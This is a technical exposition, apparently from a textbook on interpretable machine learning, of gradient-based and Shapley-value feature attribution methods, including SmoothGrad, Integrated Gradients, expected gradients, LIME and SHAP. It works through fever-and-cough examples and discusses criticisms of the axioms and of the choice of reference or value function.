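Gradients of neural networks can change sharply between nearly identical inputs. Many networks use ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z, so the network is made up of linear pieces and its gradient changes abruptly from one piece to the next. Smilkov and colleagues tracked the gradient at one pixel while gradually changing an image, too slightly for a person to notice. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the partial derivatives varied a great deal.

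Their remedy, SmoothGrad, is to add random noise to the input many times and average the gradients:

(1/n) × the sum of ∇f(x + εᵢ) over n noisy copies,

where ∇f is the gradient and each εᵢ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. They found that a σ of 10–20% of the range of the pixel values worked well, and that more than about 50 copies made little visible difference. As n grows, the average approaches the gradient of a blurred version of the score, in which each value is replaced by an average over its neighbourhood.

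The original paper's evidence for SmoothGrad is visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images and judged the smoothed maps more coherent than those from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. They acknowledge that they had no ground truth for comparison and that scattered, noisy maps might describe the network faithfully. The plain gradient is the better choice for learning how the deployed classifier reacts to a tiny change, while SmoothGrad is more informative about changes of roughly the size of σ.

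The noise can also produce impossible inputs. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad's maps to samples outside the valid range, and puts the share of this extra noise as high as 12.6% in an image experiment. Tabular data have the same problem. Noise with a standard deviation of one day gives many one-day coughs a negative length, and the classifier's behaviour on such inputs is irrelevant.

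### Saturation

A small or zero gradient does not show that a feature played no part in the prediction. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the one-feature example

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

This score rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient times input are both zero, even though x is the only feature and has raised the score from 0 to 1.

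This is called saturation, and it is common in practice. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, gradually brightened a black image into a photograph and recorded an image classifier's output for the correct class. The output rose early and then flattened, so by the end, small changes in brightness hardly affected it.

SmoothGrad helps only if the noise reaches the sloping part of the function. In the example at x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 takes the input below 1 in about 2% of draws, so the smoothed gradient is about 0.02. Explaining log-odds instead of probabilities removes the flattening caused by the conversion to probabilities, but not any flattening within the network.

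The gradient is also zero at a peak. Baehrens and colleagues describe a cluster of one class lying between two clusters of another. The class probability is highest at the centre of the middle cluster, so a small move left or right barely changes it. The second derivatives still show that the horizontal feature is the one that matters, but its effect has no sign because moving in either direction lowers the probability. Where the score is completely flat, the second derivatives are also zero, and no measurement at that point can show which feature matters.

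### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation by measuring the gradient all the way from a reference to the input. Integrated Gradients moves along the straight line x′ + α(x − x′), where x′ is the reference, x the input and α runs from 0 to 1. The attribution to feature j is

(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

which is the feature's difference from the reference multiplied by its average slope along the line.

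In the saturation example, take 0 as the reference and 2 as the input. The slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so it averages one half. Multiplying this average by 2, the difference between the input and the reference, gives 1, which equals the rise in the score.

We compare the patient with t = 2 and d = 4 to a healthy reference with t = 0 and d = 0. At a fraction α of the way along the line from the reference to the patient, t is 2α and d is 4α, so the slopes are 5α and 0.5α, which average 2.5 and 0.25 over the line. The attributions are 2 × 2.5 = 5 for temperature and 4 × 0.25 = 1 for cough. Their sum is 6, which equals the difference between the patient's log-odds of 2 and the reference's −4. Gradient times difference would give 10 and 2, a total of 12, because it applies the steep slope at the end of the line to the whole distance. A gradient at the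 input can therefore overstate a contribution as well as understate it.

The attributions sum to the change in the score, f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. As α increases, the score changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all features, of (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) times the slope for feature j. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in the score, and integrating each feature's term gives that feature's attribution. Completeness holds for any reference as long as the score is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere along the line.

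### How many steps the integral needs

Computers approximate the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the line into m equal steps, compute the gradient at the end of each step, average the m gradients and multiply by the difference from the reference. For the patient above this gives:

| Steps | Temperature | Cough | Sum | Excess over the true difference of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
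| 1 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 100% |
| 10 | 5.5 | 1.1 | 6.6 | 10% |
| 20 | 5.25 | 1.05 | 6.3 | 5% |
| 100 | 5.05 | 1.01 | 6.06 | 1% |

With one step, the method reduces to gradient times difference. If the reference is also all zeros, it reduces to gradient times input. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) notes this special case when discussing methods for explaining transformers. Computing the gradient in the middle of each step instead of at its end would give exactly 5 and 1 here, because the slopes grow at a constant rate along the line.

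The last column is the completeness check. One computes f(x) − f(x′) directly, compares it with the sum of the attributions and adds steps if the two differ too much. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was so non-linear. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains neural networks that model the Earth system, accounted for 99.4% of a change in predicted temperature with four steps. The right number depends on the model and the input, so checking is safer than copying a number from another study. Doubling the steps halves the gap in the table, and *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports roughly the same rate for a variant that follows causal paths.

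*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the completeness gap is exactly the numerical error in the integral for all the features together, so errors in individual features can cancel. Let g be the saturating function from the previous example and let the score be g(x₁) − g(x₂). For the input (2, 2) and the reference (0, 0), the correct attributions are 1 and −1. With a single step, both come out as 0. The score is 0 at both ends of the line, so the completeness gap is also 0. Rerunning with five steps changes the attributions to 0.8 and −0.8, which reveals the error.

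It is therefore worth comparing both the individual attributions and their sum across different numbers of steps. *GNN-VIEW* correlates the attributions from m steps with those from 2m. A correlation does not detect a change that scales all the attributions by the same factor, but the completeness gap does, unless their total is near zero.

A gap that does not shrink as steps are added suggests a different problem. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) shows that weighting some parts of the line more than others generally breaks completeness, however many steps are used. A sudden jump in the score also breaks completeness, because the gradients on either side do not reflect it.

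### Choosing the reference

Passing the completeness check is no evidence that the reference was a good choice, because completeness holds for every reference. Yet the choice can change even the sign of an attribution. The table shows the same patient, with a temperature of 39 °C, four days of cough and log-odds of 2, compared with different references:

| Reference | Its log-odds | Temperature | Cough | Sum |
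|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 37 °C, no cough | −4 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| B: 38 °C, eight days of cough | −1 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 3 |
| Mean of the attributions for A and B | −2.5 (mean) | 4.75 | −0.25 | 4.5 |
| A patient midway between A and B: 37.5 °C, four days | −3.25 | 5.25 | 0 | 5.25 |

A patient's cough raises the score compared with a healthy person, lowers it compared with somebody who has been coughing for eight days, and contributes nothing compared with somebody who has coughed for as long as the patient. A ranking of features is therefore hard to interpret without its reference.

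Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference with a score near zero and no signal in it, such as a black image or, for text, zeros in place of the numbers that represent each word. A near-zero score alone is not enough, because one can change a picture of a microscope very slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero. If that image were the reference, the attributions would partly describe its peculiarities. The advice also depends on the score being explained, since a probability near zero means that the class is almost certainly absent, while log-odds of zero mean a probability of one half.

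Tabular data rarely have an obvious equivalent of a black image. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. An all-zero reference would represent a patient with fatally low blood sugar. If a real patient had that reading, Integrated Gradients would assign no importance to blood sugar, because the reading equals the reference. For categories coded as 0, 1, 2 and 3, a reference of zero represents one of the categories.

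Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, compared six kinds of reference on five tabular datasets, using Integrated Gradients and three other methods. They replaced the highest-ranked features with random noise and measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell, assuming that a better ranking produces a steeper fall. All four methods were very sensitive to the reference, and no reference was best everywhere. References based on the training data's average, a constant, a blurred copy of the input or the input plus normally distributed noise generally did well. Values drawn uniformly from each feature's range and the case furthest from the input often did no better than random.

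Haug and colleagues suggest that the two poor references probably lay outside the distribution of real data. This is plausible, though they did not test it directly. The constant reference gave a good result, but they had standardised the continuous features, so a zero stood for an average value. The result therefore does not support using zeros on unstandardised data.

### Averaging over many references

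If no single reference is convincing, one can use many. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) proposed expected gradients in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. This method averages Integrated Gradients over references drawn from the training data, so the attributions add up to the score minus the average score of the references. Using the average patient as a single reference gives a different result, as the last two rows of the table above show. The average patient may also be impossible. For example, if 30% of patients have a condition, the average patient has 0.3 of it.

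A full integral for every reference would be expensive. Instead, expected gradients draws one reference and one random position α on the line from that reference to the input, computes

(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)),

and averages over many such draws. Each draw needs only one gradient. The price is random error, and Sturmfels and colleagues observe that completeness takes more samples to reach than with a single reference. Running separate integrals gives more control. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains the uncertainty of language models, used 128 references, with 512 points on the line for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five. That came to 73,216 gradients for the final estimate, compared with 262,144 if every reference had received 2,048.

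Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients, Integrated Gradients and plain gradients on 18 measures, using synthetic data with correlated features. Each measure keeps or removes the features that an attribution ranks highest and records the effect on the model. Expected gradients came first on 17 measures, but usually by a small margin. On the measure that keeps the features with the most positive attributions, expected gradients scored 3.73, Integrated Gradients 3.67, plain gradients 0.10 and a random ranking 0.03.

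Plain gradients did very badly on that measure but much better when it ignored signs, scoring 0.84, against 0.91 for both of the other methods and 0.59 for a random ranking. A likely reason is that a gradient's sign does not show whether this particular input has a high or a low value of the feature, so we cannot tell from it whether the feature raised or lowered the score. Plain gradients may still be adequate for ranking features by absolute size.

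Sturmfels and colleagues show that if the references are noisy copies of the input, expected gradients closely resembles the version of SmoothGrad that multiplies gradients by the input. However, expected gradients multiplies the gradients by only the noise, while SmoothGrad multiplies them by the whole noisy input.

### The axioms and the Aumann–Shapley value

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for Integrated Gradients mainly from axioms, because they thought experiments could not separate the faults of an attribution method from those of the model. Their first axiom, sensitivity, requires a feature to get a non-zero attribution if the input and the reference differ only in that feature and have different scores. Plain gradients violate this axiom in the saturation example. Any method that satisfies completeness also satisfies sensitivity, since the one differing feature must then account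 for the whole difference in score.

The second axiom, implementation invariance, requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same attributions. Gradients satisfy it because they depend only on the function. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation violate it; they pass a prediction back through a network's layers by special rules. Integrated Gradients also gives zero attribution to a feature that the function ignores. If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. If two features are interchangeable in the function and have equal values in both the input and the reference, they get equal attributions.

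Economists had reached the same formula decades earlier. Suppose several participants share the cost of a project, which depends on how much each of them demands. The Aumann–Shapley rule, from a 1974 book by Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, scales everyone's demand up from zero in fixed proportions. Each participant pays their demand multiplied by its average marginal cost over that increase. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero reference is the same rule, with features as the participants, their values as the demands and the score as the cost.

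Changing the features in fixed proportions affects their attributions. For the score min(x₁, x₂), the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 3), x₁ is the smaller feature all along the line, so it gets the whole attribution of 1. The ordinary Shapley value, which switches features from reference to input one at a time, gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two somewhat subjective.

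They also claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that treats interchangeable features equally. This was wrong, because Lerma and Lucas found other single-path methods that satisfy all the axioms, as Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) report in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*. The symmetry axiom, which requires this equal treatment, applies only when the two features have equal values at both ends of the path, so a method can follow the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others.

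*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) repaired the claim by adding an axiom that changing a feature's units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, must not change any attribution. A path that satisfies this axiom must keep the same shape for every input and reference, so it cannot be straight in some cases and curved in others. Among paths on which no feature reverses direction, only the straight line satisfies both axioms.

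Their other three characterisations do not assume a path. One relies on proportionality, which requires that if the score depends only on the sum of the features, each feature's attribution is proportional to its value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this suits cost sharing better than explaining models, where the features may be quantities that make little sense to add, such as a temperature and a number of days. Another requires that if one feature's slope never exceeds a second feature's anywhere between the reference and the input, its attribution per unit of change does not exceed the second's either. This seems natural if one thinks of importance as a slope, at least when the features have comparable units.

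The last characterisation starts from products of powers, such as the score t²d. With a reference of zero, Integrated Gradients gives two thirds of this score to t and one third to d, in proportion to their exponents, while the Shapley value gives each half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive, using a more extreme example with exponents of 100 and 1. But there is a reasonable argument for dividing the credit equally, because setting either feature to its reference value would reduce the score to zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn do not claim that their theorems settle the matter, and think it unlikely that any single attribution method is best.

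## Dividing a prediction among features with the Shapley value

Integrated Gradients moves all the features from the reference to the input together. The Shapley method instead adds them one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the score when that feature is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the features.

In the earlier example, the classifier has log-odds −4 + t² + 0.25td, the patient has t = 2 and d = 4, and the healthy reference has t = 0 and d = 0. If temperature changes from the reference value to the patient's first, it raises the log-odds by 4, and cough then raises them by 2. If cough changes first, it adds nothing, because this classifier responds to cough only in combination with fever. Temperature then raises the log-odds by 6. Averaged over the two orders, temperature adds 5 and cough adds 1. Integrated Gradients gave the same attributions because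 the only term that combines the two features, 0.25td, contains both to the same power.

### The formula and its origin

Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 for games in which players cooperate and then have to divide what they earn. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects. Let v(S) be the amount that a group S of players can earn without the others. Player i's Shapley value is the sum, over all groups S that do not contain i, of

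|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of players and |S| the number in the group. The square bracket is what i adds by joining S. There are n! possible orders, and in |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! of them exactly the members of S come before i, so the fraction is the share of orders in which i joins that group.

Lundberg and Lee use the example of three men whose joint profit in dollars equals the highest number of questions that any of them answered correctly. A got 5 right, B got 4 and C got none, so they earn $5. The table shows what each man adds to the profit in each order:

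| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Shapley showed that this is the only division that satisfies four axioms. The shares must add up to the total (efficiency). Players who add the same amount to every group must get equal shares (symmetry), and a player who never adds anything must get nothing. When two games are combined, each player's share must be the sum of their shares in the separate games (additivity).

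The Shapley value explains a prediction by treating the features as players. The value function v(S) is the score when only the features in S are known. Efficiency is then the same as completeness, because the attributions add up to the score with every feature known minus the score with none known.

### Earlier uses in statistics and machine learning

Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, used the Shapley value to compare correlated predictors in a linear regression. They divided R², the share of the label's variance that the regression explains, among the predictors. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, points out that they had reinvented a method from a 1980 book by Lindeman, Merenda and Gold. That method enters the predictors in every possible order and averages the amount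 each adds to the explained variance.

These shares can differ a lot from the weights. Suppose the label depends only on x₁, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. A regression on both features gives x₂ a weight of zero. But x₂ explains 0.8² = 64% of what the full regression explains if it enters first, and adds nothing if it enters second, so its Shapley share is the average of the two, 32%. Grömping considers a non-zero share reasonable if x₂ influences the label through x₁, but not if x₂ is only an effect of x₁. The regression is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the data which applies. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) reports a related criticism by Verdinelli and Wasserman. With a value function based on predictive power, a feature gets zero importance only if it is independent of the label and of all the other features,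 which makes the Shapley value a poor tool for feature selection.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, applied the Shapley value to single predictions. Earlier methods withheld one feature at a time, which fails when features can substitute for each other. In their example, a classifier computes "x₁ OR x₂" and both inputs are 1. Withholding either input leaves the output at 1, so the earlier methods give both features zero importance.

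Their method also covers the case where both features are hidden. They treat all values of a hidden feature as equally likely, so the expected output with neither feature known is 3/4. Revealing either feature raises it to 1, and revealing the other then adds nothing. Each feature therefore adds 1/4 when it is revealed first and 0 when it is revealed second, for an average of 1/8. The two averages sum to 1/4, the difference between the prediction of 1 and the expectation of 3/4.

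They reached these numbers by splitting the interaction between the two features equally. Each feature alone contributes 1/4, but together they contribute only 1/4 instead of 1/2, so their interaction is −1/4. Each feature takes half of that, which leaves it with 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8. Štrumbelj and Kononenko proved that splitting every interaction equally among the features involved always gives the Shapley value.

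### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME fits a small linear model that approximates the classifier around one input and uses that model's weights as the explanation, without using game theory.

It first describes the input by components that are either present or absent, such as the words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. It then switches off random subsets of these components, runs the classifier on each altered input z and records the probability f(z) of the class. Altered inputs that resemble the original count for more in the fit. Their weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ is a width that the user sets. Finally, LIME chooses the weights of the linear model g to minimise the sum of

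exp(−D²/σ²) × (f(z) − g(z′))²,

where z′ is the list of ones and zeros that records which components are present in z. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues allow only K components, which they select with the lasso before refitting by least squares.

The kernel width σ can change the sign of a feature's weight. In another example from Lundberg and Lee, a sickness score is 5 if a patient has only one of fever and cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if neither. For a patient with both symptoms, suppose that LIME queries all four combinations and multiplies a query's weight in the fit by r for each symptom removed. Least squares then gives each symptom a weight of (5r − 3) / (1 + r). A very wide kernel has r close to 1 and gives each symptom a weight close to 1. A narrower kernel with r = 0.5 gives each −0.33, and as r approaches 0 the weights approach −3. The narrow fit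 mainly reflects the rise from 2 to 5 when one symptom is removed, while the wide fit gives as much weight to the rise from 0 to 5 when a healthy person develops one symptom.

LIME also has to approximate a probability, which lies between 0 and 1, with an unbounded linear function. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses fitting the log-odds instead. This is more natural mathematically, but the weights then describe changes in log-odds, which are further removed from the classifier's decision. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge more basic limits. If an image classifier labels sepia-toned pictures as "retro", no set of patches can explain why. And if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input, no linear model may fit it, though the error on the sampled inputs shows when this happens.

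LIME can still be very useful for finding gross faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanations showed that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", a fault that the accuracy figure had not revealed. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

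### Additive feature attribution

Lundberg and Lee observed that LIME's linear model has the same form as several other explanations. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of their SHAP paper, had already extended Štrumbelj's method to cover some of them. The 2017 paper defines an additive feature attribution as an explanation of the form

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φₙz′ₙ,

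where z′ⱼ is 1 if feature j is present and 0 if it is absent. The explanation is linear in presence and absence, not in the feature values. If temperature has φ = 5, having the patient's actual temperature instead of an absent one accounts for 5 units of score. Unlike a linear weight, this is not an effect per degree.

Each method also needs a rule for converting a list of ones and zeros back into something that the model can process. Lundberg and Lee placed six methods in the class:

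| Method | What happens to an absent feature |
|---|---|
| LIME | The word disappears, or the average of neighbouring pixels replaces the image patch |
| DeepLIFT | The feature takes a reference value |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | The feature takes the value zero |
| Shapley regression values | Someone retrains the model without it |
| Shapley sampling values | The feature takes values sampled from the training data |
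| Quantitative input influence | Almost the same as for Shapley sampling values |

Lundberg and Lee credit Shapley regression values to Lipovetsky and Conklin, and Shapley sampling values to Štrumbelj and Kononenko. The first attribution is slightly loose, because Lundberg and Lee describe dividing a single prediction, while Lipovetsky and Conklin divided R² for a whole dataset.

### Three properties and Theorem 1

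Lundberg and Lee wanted an additive attribution to have three properties. One is *local accuracy*, their name for completeness, which requires φ₀ and the attributions to add up to the model's score when all the patient's features are present. LIME does not guarantee this. In the sickness example with r = 1, its fitted constant is 2 and each symptom gets 1, for a total of 4, but the model's score is 2.

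*Missingness* requires an attribution of zero for a feature that is already absent from the input. All six methods satisfy it.

*Consistency* requires that if a feature adds at least as much in a second model as in the first, whichever other features are present, its attribution must not be lower in the second. Suppose the sickness score for patients with both symptoms rises from 2 to 4. Fever still adds 5 when it comes first, but when it comes after cough it now subtracts 1 instead of 3. Fever's attribution must therefore stay the same or rise, and its Shapley value rises from 1 to 2.

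According to Theorem 1 of the paper, the Shapley values are the only additive attribution with all three properties. Any other method in the class therefore violates local accuracy or consistency. Lundberg and Lee's proof relies on a 1985 theorem by the economist Peyton Young. The result already appears in an earlier version, *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982). Young replaced additivity with a condition equivalent to consistency and showed that only the Shapley value satisfies this condition together with efficiency and symmetry.

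The argument goes roughly as follows. Suppose a feature adds as much to each set of other features in one model as it does in another. Consistency then applies in both directions, so the feature must have the same attribution in both models. Take a model whose score never changes. By symmetry all its attributions are equal, and by efficiency they add up to zero, so each is zero. If a feature never adds anything in some other model, it adds the same amounts there as in the constant model, so its attribution must be zero there too.

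Next, we write the value function as a sum of interaction terms, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko do. Each term is a fixed amount that counts only if every feature in a certain group is present. The sickness score has terms of 5 for fever, 5 for cough and −8 for the pair. Deleting a term does not change what features outside its group add, so their attributions stay the same. Features that belong to every group are interchangeable, so they must share whatever remains equally. We can therefore determine every attribution by starting with no terms and adding them one at a time. Each term is divided equally among the features in its group, which gives the Shapley value. Fever and cough each get 5 − 4 = 1.

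This argument uses symmetry twice, but Lundberg and Lee's theorem doesn't list symmetry as a condition. They believed that consistency implied it. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) shows that it doesn't. A counterexample is the rule that adds the features in one fixed order and gives each feature the amount it adds to the prediction. With fever first, fever gets 5 and cough gets −3. These add up to 2, as local accuracy requires, and the rule is consistent because each attribution is one of the amounts that the feature adds. But the rule treats two interchangeable symptoms differently, so it isn't the Shapley value.

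Theorem 1 is therefore false as printed but true if symmetry is added as a condition. Van Batenburg also found that the printed formula can break local accuracy. In an example with three features, one of them absent, the attributions sum to 1 instead of 2. The thesis corrects the formula, restricts symmetry and consistency to the features present in the input, and proves the repaired theorem. The error is easy to fix, but it means that anyone who defends Shapley values by their uniqueness has to defend symmetry as well.

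### Evidence from people and from masked digits

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether Shapley values match human judgement. They assumed that a good explanation of a simple model should agree with the explanations of people who understand it. They asked 30 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online labour marketplace, to assign credit for the sickness score of a patient with both symptoms, and 52 people to divide the three men's profit. The participants' answers agreed much more closely with the Shapley values than with the results of LIME or DeepLIFT.

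The sickness question is a weak test of Theorem 1 because the two symptoms are interchangeable, so any method that treats them equally and divides the whole score of 2 must give 1 to each. The profit question is more informative because the Shapley division of $3, $2 and $0 differs from the results of two other methods. An equal split would give each man $1.67, and Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero would give all $5 to A, who has the highest score everywhere on the line.

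But that question was about how to share money, which is the problem the Shapley value was designed for. People who find a division of profit fair might still want something else from an explanation of a medical classifier. The paper also reports the most common answer in each group but not how many people gave it. In both studies the participants knew how the model worked, so neither tested whether attributions help people who don't already understand a model.

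The third experiment used a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. For an image of an 8, Lundberg and Lee used each method to pick the 20% of pixels whose removal should do most to turn it into a 3. They then masked those pixels and measured the change in log-odds over 20 random images. Methods that approximated Shapley values more closely did better. For example, a new version of DeepLIFT did better than the old one.

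This tests the attributions against the network's behaviour, but only for one network and 20 images. The methods also explained different scores, which may account for some of the difference between their results. Both versions of DeepLIFT explained a normalised version of the network's last linear layer, while SHAP and LIME explained its final output.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees unique Shapley values only for a given value function v, and v depends on the reference. The same patient's cough has a Shapley value of 1 against the healthy reference, but −1.5 against the earlier reference patient with 38 °C and eight days of cough (t = 1, d = 8). This is the average of the −1 it adds if it changes first and the −2 it adds if it changes second. Both divisions satisfy every property in the theorem. As Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) note in *Beyond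 Shapley Values*, the axioms govern only how the values of the different sets are combined, and no way of combining them can correct a badly chosen value function.

The theorem also takes the choice of features as given. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show that adding a redundant feature can change the attributions of all the others. In the hospital example, cough and fever each have a Shapley value of 1 when there is one thermometer. Suppose the hospital adds a second thermometer that always agrees with the first, and that either reading is enough to establish a fever. Cough then adds 5 in the third of the orders where it comes first and subtracts 3 in the rest, so its Shapley value is 5/3 − 2 = −1/3. The two thermometers together get 7/3. Cough's attribution changes from positive to negative,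 although every patient's score stays the same.

### Whether a fair division is an explanation

Kumar and colleagues' main objection is that the axioms describe a fair way to divide a payoff, but nothing shows that people who ask for an explanation want a fair division. They argue that this problem remains even when everyone agrees on the value function and the list of features.

One of their examples has a single feature x, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the score 2 − (x − 1)². The average score is 0. A person with x = 1 has a score of 2, so the feature's Shapley value is 2. This is the maximum score, so any change in x would lower it. A positive attribution for an above-average x therefore doesn't mean that raising x would raise the score, which makes attributions of this kind a poor guide for someone who wants a better outcome.

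Another example is a score that multiplies independent features, each with a mean of zero. If any feature is unknown, the expected score is 0, so the last feature added gets all the credit. Averaged over all orderings, every feature gets an equal share. With x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0.1, both get 0.5. Kumar and colleagues regard this as uninformative, because the attributions are equal however different the values are. That seems too harsh to me as a general verdict on equal splits, since the expected score would drop to its average if either feature were unknown, but the attributions can't rank the features in such a model.

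Kumar and colleagues also draw on research into how people explain things. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and they choose the comparison that matters to them. Shapley values can be read as explaining why the score is f(x) rather than the average score, but there may be no actual case with that score. Each Shapley value also averages many comparisons, one for each set of features that might already be present, and most of these may not interest the person asking.

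Their evidence about users supports the same conclusion. They cite a 2020 study by Kaur and others in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's output represented but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. In a 2019 experiment by Weerts and others, SHAP did not measurably help people judge whether predictions were correct. These findings concern how people use the software, so training users better might change them, but it would not change the result for 2 − (x − 1)².

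Part of the objection concerns additivity. Kumar and colleagues quote the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who call it "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms. Without additivity, one could give an equal share to every feature that has any effect. Young's theorem partly addresses this objection, because it derives the Shapley value from consistency without assuming additivity. But the attributions are the same, so the examples above still apply.

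Il Idrissi and colleagues largely accept the objection and agree that the axioms do little to justify Shapley values as explanations. They make the more modest claim that completeness is the property that matters, because it ties the attributions to the quantity being explained. Many other divisions are also complete, such as those that average over the orders with unequal weights or split each interaction unequally.

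Some of these alternatives suit particular purposes better. Frye, Feige and Rowat proposed using only orders in which causes come before their effects. If fever were known to cause the cough, fever would get 5 and cough −3, as in van Batenburg's counterexample. That division is reasonable when the features are not on an equal footing. Il Idrissi and colleagues give an example with the score x₁ + x₂ and a third feature that the model ignores but that is correlated with x₁. If the correlation is 0.8, the Shapley shares of the score's variance are 34%, 50% and 16%. A rule based on proportional division gives 50%, 50% and 0%, which is better for someone who wants to know what the model uses.

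Every rule of this kind loses information because it reduces 2ⁿ scores to n attributions. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) proves that, with three or more features, one can alter a value function so that its Shapley values stay the same but a different order of adding the features keeps the score highest on average. Even with two features, a model in which fever and cough each simply add 1 to the score gives a patient with both symptoms the same Shapley values as the sickness score does, 1 and 1. If the cough clears up, the simple model's score falls from 2 to 1, while the sickness score rises from 2 to 5. Someone who needs to know the effect of losing the cough should compute the score without it.

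## Choosing what it means for a feature to be absent

A Shapley value depends on the score a classifier would give with only some of the features. Most classifiers cannot run with a feature missing, so someone has to choose what to put in its place, and that choice defines the value function v. According to Sarpong and Commey, this is often the most consequential choice in Shapley attribution. It can determine whether a feature the classifier never uses gets no credit or ranks above one it does use.

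### Three value functions

Let S be the set of known features, x_S the patient's values for them, and R the remaining features. A single-reference value function gives the absent features the values of one reference input x′:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R).

The interventional value function replaces them with the values of a randomly chosen patient and averages the score over many such patients:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)].

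The conditional value function also averages over patients, but only over those who share the known values:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S].

If the known feature is a temperature of 39 °C, the interventional version draws heart rates from everybody in the dataset, while the conditional version draws them only from people with that temperature. Some authors call the interventional version marginal and the conditional version observational.

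Interventional attributions are the average of single-reference attributions over all the references, just as expected gradients averages Integrated Gradients.

When the features are independent, conditioning on x_S does not change the distribution of the other features, X_R. The interventional and conditional versions therefore have the same v(S) for every set S, and the same Shapley values.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses the score x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), with normally distributed features that have mean 0 and variance 1. If the features are independent, the interventional and conditional Shapley values are both 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.8, the interventional values stay the same, but the conditional values become 1, 2.4 and 2.6.

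### A feature that the classifier ignores

The difference is clearest when a classifier ignores one of two correlated features. Suppose x₁ is a patient's temperature, x₂ is their heart rate, and the score is just x₁. Both features are normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from their means, with a correlation of 0.8. The expected temperature of a patient with heart rate x₂ is then 0.8x₂.

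| Known features | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature | x₁ | x₁ |
| Heart rate | 0 | 0.8x₂ |
| Both | x₁ | x₁ |

Under the interventional version, heart rate adds nothing in either order, so temperature gets the whole score. Under the conditional version, heart rate adds 0.8x₂ if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.4x₂, which leaves x₁ − 0.4x₂ for temperature. For a patient with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the interventional values are 1 for temperature and 0 for heart rate. The conditional values are 0.2 and 0.8, so heart rate gets four times as much credit as temperature, even though the classifier uses only temperature.

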